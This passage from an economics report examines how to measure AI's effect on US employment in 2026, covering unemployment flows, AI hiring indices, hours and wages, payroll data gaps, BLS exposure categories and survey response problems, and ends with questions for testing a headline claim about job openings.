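The household survey offers a view from the side of the unemployed. There were 7.109 million unemployed people in September 2026 and 7.068 million in October. Of October's total, 2.170 million had been unemployed for less than five weeks, so the other 4.898 million must already have been unemployed in September. The share of September's unemployed who had left unemployment by October was therefore:

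1 − 4.898 / 7.109 ≈ 0.31

That 31 percent includes people who stopped looking as well as people who found work, so the share who found work can't be higher than that. Data that follow the same people from month to month give a higher exit rate, around 45 percent. One reason is that someone who pauses her search for a few weeks counts as leaving unemployment in those data, but may tell the next survey interviewer that she has been looking for months. Following one measure over time is safer than comparing the two.

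How long people have been unemployed is a misleading substitute for measures of job-finding. In November the median was 12.2 weeks, a five-year high, and 28.0 percent of the unemployed had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger calls this a false signal. Nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, so those who remain have been looking longer on average. If 1.93 million people are long-term unemployed, they are 24.7 percent of 7.8 million unemployed people but 28.0 percent of 6.9 million. The long-term share has risen because there are fewer short-term unemployed people, but the number of long-term unemployed hasn't fallen.

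Indexes of AI hiring have a similar problem with the denominator. The best known, from the OECD, is the growth of AI-skilled hiring minus the growth of all hiring. It rises by about five points if AI-skilled hiring grows 5 percent and other hiring is flat, but also if AI-skilled hiring is flat and total hiring falls 5 percent. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that no amount of data makes it possible to recover AI's effect on employment from such an index alone. They want providers to publish the underlying counts. That would remove one source of error, but a third factor could still drive both hiring and employment.

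They also tested the index on European countries. A higher value was associated with slightly lower employment growth, but the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times the estimate. In the data through 2025, the relationship disappeared when they left out 2021, the year of a break in the employment survey.

### Hours and pay

Employers can respond to AI by cutting hours instead of jobs, but the totals show little sign of this. The average private-sector workweek was 34.4 hours in October 2026, up from 34.2 a year earlier, and total hours rose by 1.3 percent. The number of people working part time who wanted full-time work jumped by 339,000 in October, but that is only one month's change.

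BLS measures paid hours, so if an accountant on a fixed salary uses AI to finish 40 hours of work in 30, the figures don't change unless her employer reduces her paid time. Average hours can also rise when part-time workers lose their jobs.

Workers may also keep their jobs on worse terms. According to Rainey, prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to November, faster than hourly pay, so average real pay fell by about 0.7 percent. That figure does not link the fall to AI.

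In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations by how much people used Claude for their tasks. In the high-use occupations, they found a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. If they are right, someone who looked only at employment would have missed the effect on wages.

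The study's headline number is easy to misread. The study estimates a loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, so the figure appears to mean that pay was 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. If wage growth had merely slowed by 6.7 percent, say from 1.00 to 0.93 percent a year, the first-year loss on the same salary would be about $50. The study also reports a 24.3 percent decline for service workers, which is hard to believe after so few years of AI use. It is weak evidence of how much AI has lowered pay, though it does give good reason to watch pay.

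### Payroll records and new firms

ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers. The Stanford study of young workers also excludes every business founded after January 2021, because it uses only firms with records for every month since then.

Excluding new firms could greatly change a study's result. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that, as computers spread, firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later had 42 percent of all payroll jobs by 1998, while older firms had lost 5.7 million jobs. A study of only the older firms would have found a large loss, even though total employment grew by 37 million.

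Even complete payroll data record new work late, because founders and freelancers often work before anyone is on a payroll. In 2024 the number of US businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million, compared with a net gain of 0.89 million private payroll jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the counts don't show whether AI contributed to the increase. In one of Esposito and Zhang's simulations, paid hours fall by 0.23 percent before recovering, but the records show a fall of 0.6 to 1.0 percent if new work takes an average of one to three years to appear in them.

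One proposed indicator is the "net reinstatement ratio", which divides the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that AI has displaced. A value above one would mean that new activities created more paid work than AI removed. The ratio is the right quantity in principle, but its denominator depends on how much people would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

For every indicator in the table, it is hard to tell whether AI caused a change. If the prime-age ratio fell to 79 percent next year, a recession or a change in benefits could explain it as easily as AI could. To attribute any of the fall to AI, researchers need a comparison group that faced the same conditions but had less exposure to AI. Comparisons within firms use workers in less exposed jobs as that group, but those workers also differ in other ways, such as education.

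A comparison group doesn't guarantee an answer, either. Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between an industry's AI exposure and its job gains or losses up to early 2026. Their model predicts that result if AI spreads over about seven years, but the result is also consistent with AI having no effect on payrolls.

### Hours of AI use

Exposure scores and usage data often disagree. In a review for Brookings, Kolko notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. A researcher who classifies clerks by exposure could therefore attribute a fall in their employment to a technology that few of them use. A researcher who relies on usage data could make the reverse mistake, because an employer might automate clerks' work without any clerk using a chatbot.

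Measured hours of AI use would be a better indicator than exposure scores or counts of chatbot conversations, because ten short conversations may take less time than one long one. Meng and Chen call for such figures by detailed occupation, which would remove the weakest assumption behind their limits on displacement. But the figures would show only where AI could be saving time, not whether employers respond by hiring fewer people.

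### What statistical agencies have added

The main new official product by late 2026 is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), published on August 27 with the agency's new employment projections. It sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. According to Nordqvist's *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026), the underlying data combine five outside measures, two of them based on actual AI use.

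A common public classification should make studies easier to compare, since researchers have so far chosen among many competing scores. But "very high exposure" will be as easy to misquote as the 47 percent figure was. According to TechInformed, BLS warns that the categories don't distinguish between automating a task and helping someone do it, and that they are not forecasts of employment, wages, adoption or replacement. The categories are also relative, so an occupation could stay in the same one even if AI became twice as capable at every job.

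The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already been using exposure scores internally. According to its slides, staff used two published sets of scores to find the occupations most likely to be affected, then studied trends in those occupations before adjusting the projections. In its guidance, the agency calls the uncertainty about AI "very high" and says the exact effect of new technologies ten years out is "impossible to predict with precision".

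Less visible work on the surveys themselves may matter more. The Census Bureau (2026) announced a public update in November on the project it began with BLS in 2023 to modernize the household survey. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) lists the reasons, including years of falling response rates, higher costs and people who are harder to reach. Response rates have also fallen in the payroll survey, as BLS economists Manning and Mance acknowledge in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Four of the six indicators in the table depend on these two surveys or on the employer survey behind the hires rate. If the people who stop answering are more likely to be out of work, new questions about AI won't correct the resulting bias.

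### Questions to put to any claim

Irwin's article of December 1, 2026 is headlined "Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields". The claim is reassuring, and five questions are enough to find out how reassuring it is.

- Which population? The figures count vacancies, not people. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. These are industries, so the vacancies could be for analysts, security guards or engineers who install AI.
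- Which ages? The survey doesn't ask, so the increase could consist entirely of jobs for experienced workers.
- Compared with when? The comparison is with September, one month earlier. Total openings rose by 214,000, which BLS described as "little changed", according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The two industries together gained 270,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell by 56,000.
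- Measured or projected? Measured, but the numbers are preliminary and come from a sample.
- Conditional on what? The news is good for exposed workers only if employers fill the openings, and fill them with people like them. Total hires fell by 104,000 in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), and the hires rate stayed at 3.4 percent.

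The increase in openings is some evidence that demand for office workers isn't collapsing. It would be stronger evidence if it lasted several months and hiring in the same industries also rose. To say anything about AI, one would also need to know which occupations the openings were for.
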